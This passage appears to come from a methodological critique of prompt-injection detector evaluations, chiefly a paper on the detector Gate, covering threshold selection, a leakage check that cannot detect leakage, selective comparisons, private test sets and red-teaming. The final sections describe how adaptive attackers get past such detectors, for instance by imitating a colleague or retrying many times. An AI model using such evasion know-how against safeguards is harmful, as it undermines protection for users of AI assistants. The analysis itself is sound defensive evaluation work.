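Goehausen and Sousa put this baseline at 84.4%, so *p* is about 73%. The F1 of 97.4% is 13 points above what a developer could get without a detector. The reported precision of 99.6% also depends on this share of attacks. With the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 prompts, it would be about 9%.

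The thresholds with the highest F1 in the five folds were 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, which span almost half of the possible range. The paper nevertheless describes them as tightly clustered and presents them as evidence that its results are stable. F1 varied only between 98.48% and 98.68%, so it evidently depends very little on the threshold here, and similar F1 scores can't show that the folds agreed on one. These thresholds also maximize F1 without a limit on false alarms, so they provide little evidence about the stability of the stricter threshold used for the headline result.

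The report gives conflicting accounts of how Goehausen and Sousa chose that stricter threshold. In one, they searched over the same predictions that they later scored, and in the other, they used separate validation data. If the first account is right, the resulting error is probably small. About 3,260 of the prompts are harmless, so an FPR of 1% means about 33 false alarms, and the rate on new prompts from the same sources would probably be between 0.7% and 1.4%. But the error could be larger, because they searched for a combination of thresholds, which can overfit more than a single one.

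One of their checks for leakage cannot detect leakage. They shuffled the labels, scored the detector's existing predictions against them, and took the chance-level result as evidence that the detector had not exploited leaked information. But shuffling breaks the link between predictions and labels regardless of what caused it, so even a detector that had memorized every test prompt would score at chance.

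The reported result doesn't match the described check. At the published error rates, the detector flags roughly 70% to 73% of the prompts, so its F1 against shuffled labels should be about 72% or 73%. A detector would get the reported 84.4% by flagging everything. Perhaps the software chose a new threshold after the shuffle, since flagging everything maximizes F1 when the scores are unrelated to the labels.

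A useful version of the check would shuffle the labels, give all copies of a prompt the same random label, and retrain the detector. A detector that then beat chance on the held-out prompts could only have done so through leakage. Goehausen and Sousa say their software can retrain on shuffled labels, but they don't include this in the routine check.

The grouped folds are a better safeguard, but the headline figures come from the ordinary folds, which divide prompts at random. The report's text and tables don't give the difference between the two. Neither kind of fold keeps sources apart. The LODO test does, but its results appear only in a chart. Goehausen and Sousa say that the LODO average bounds the drop on unfamiliar data, but results on a new source can be worse than the average. According to the text, those on one benchmark, ilion-bench, are well below it.

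Ordinary cross-validation can also make comparisons with competing detectors unfair, because Gate trains on other prompts from each benchmark before its developers score it there. Some competitors may have had the same advantage, but others may never have trained on those benchmarks. Gate's LODO results would be a fairer comparison for the second group.

The comparisons at equal FPRs favor Gate because the thresholds were set on the scored prompts, and also because the comparisons are reported selectively. In the column for the best competitors, Goehausen and Sousa include one only when changing the threshold improves Gate's result. On BIPIA, for example, Gate's F1 is 80.2% at the global threshold, below the leading competitor's 88.0%, but it rises to 91.9% with a threshold chosen for the 125 BIPIA prompts. The summary of rankings is also selective, since it counts Gate's first, second and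 third places but omits the benchmarks where Gate came fourth, fifth and seventh.

The results are good evidence that this kind of detector can separate attacks from harmless prompts when both come from collections it trained on. They are much weaker evidence about the model customers would buy, which Goehausen and Sousa say has additional training on internal data and may perform differently.

### Private test sets and fresh red-teaming

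Developers can't accidentally train on a private test set or tune their detector to its prompts, so it can stay useful for longer. But outsiders can't check its labels, look for duplicates or repeat the test. Lakera, for example, advertises a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% to 0.2%. Goehausen and Sousa, who compete with Lakera, say this figure comes from an internal benchmark and a detector calibrated for each customer. Li and Liu measured an FPR of 17.4% for Lakera's detector on harmless prompts from the public WildGuard collection. The figures could both be right, since the prompts and settings differ, but a customer can't tell which is closer to the rate they would see on their own traffic.

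An independent organization could keep the test prompts private and publish only their sources, the labeling rules, a sample and a checksum. It should also limit how often a developer can submit a detector, because developers can use repeated scores to tune a detector to prompts they have never read. Publishing the whole set once it is retired would let others check the old results.

Fresh red-teaming adds attacks that no existing collection contains, from people who can adapt to the detector. Its results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the testers' skill, time and pay. They can also rest on very few successes. In Cunningham and colleagues' final test, people made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, the testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

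Developers can save red-teaming attempts and run later versions of the detector on them, which makes comparisons repeatable. But the saved attempts are another fixed test, written to attack an older detector. A new version may stop all of them and still have weaknesses of its own, so it needs fresh red-teaming too.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that defenses that did well on fixed prompts were defeated by attackers who adapted to them. A test on fixed prompts can therefore show what share of similar attacks and of harmless traffic a detector flags at a stated threshold, but not what share of determined attackers will fail.

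A detection rate is an average over a mix of attacks that the testers chose, and real attackers may use a different mix. If everyone who attacked the email assistant imitated a colleague, detection would fall from 79% to 56%. It could fall further if they found a technique outside the tested slices. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, and could then reuse the one that worked.

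Tehabsim and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who submit published jailbreaks and don't adapt to the detector. Fomin warns that even a small drop under LODO doesn't guarantee safety.

A bad result on fixed prompts is more conclusive than a good one. If a detector misses published attacks, anyone can copy them to get past the detector. Even if it catches them all, the email company still has to assume that some injections will get through when it decides what its assistant may do.
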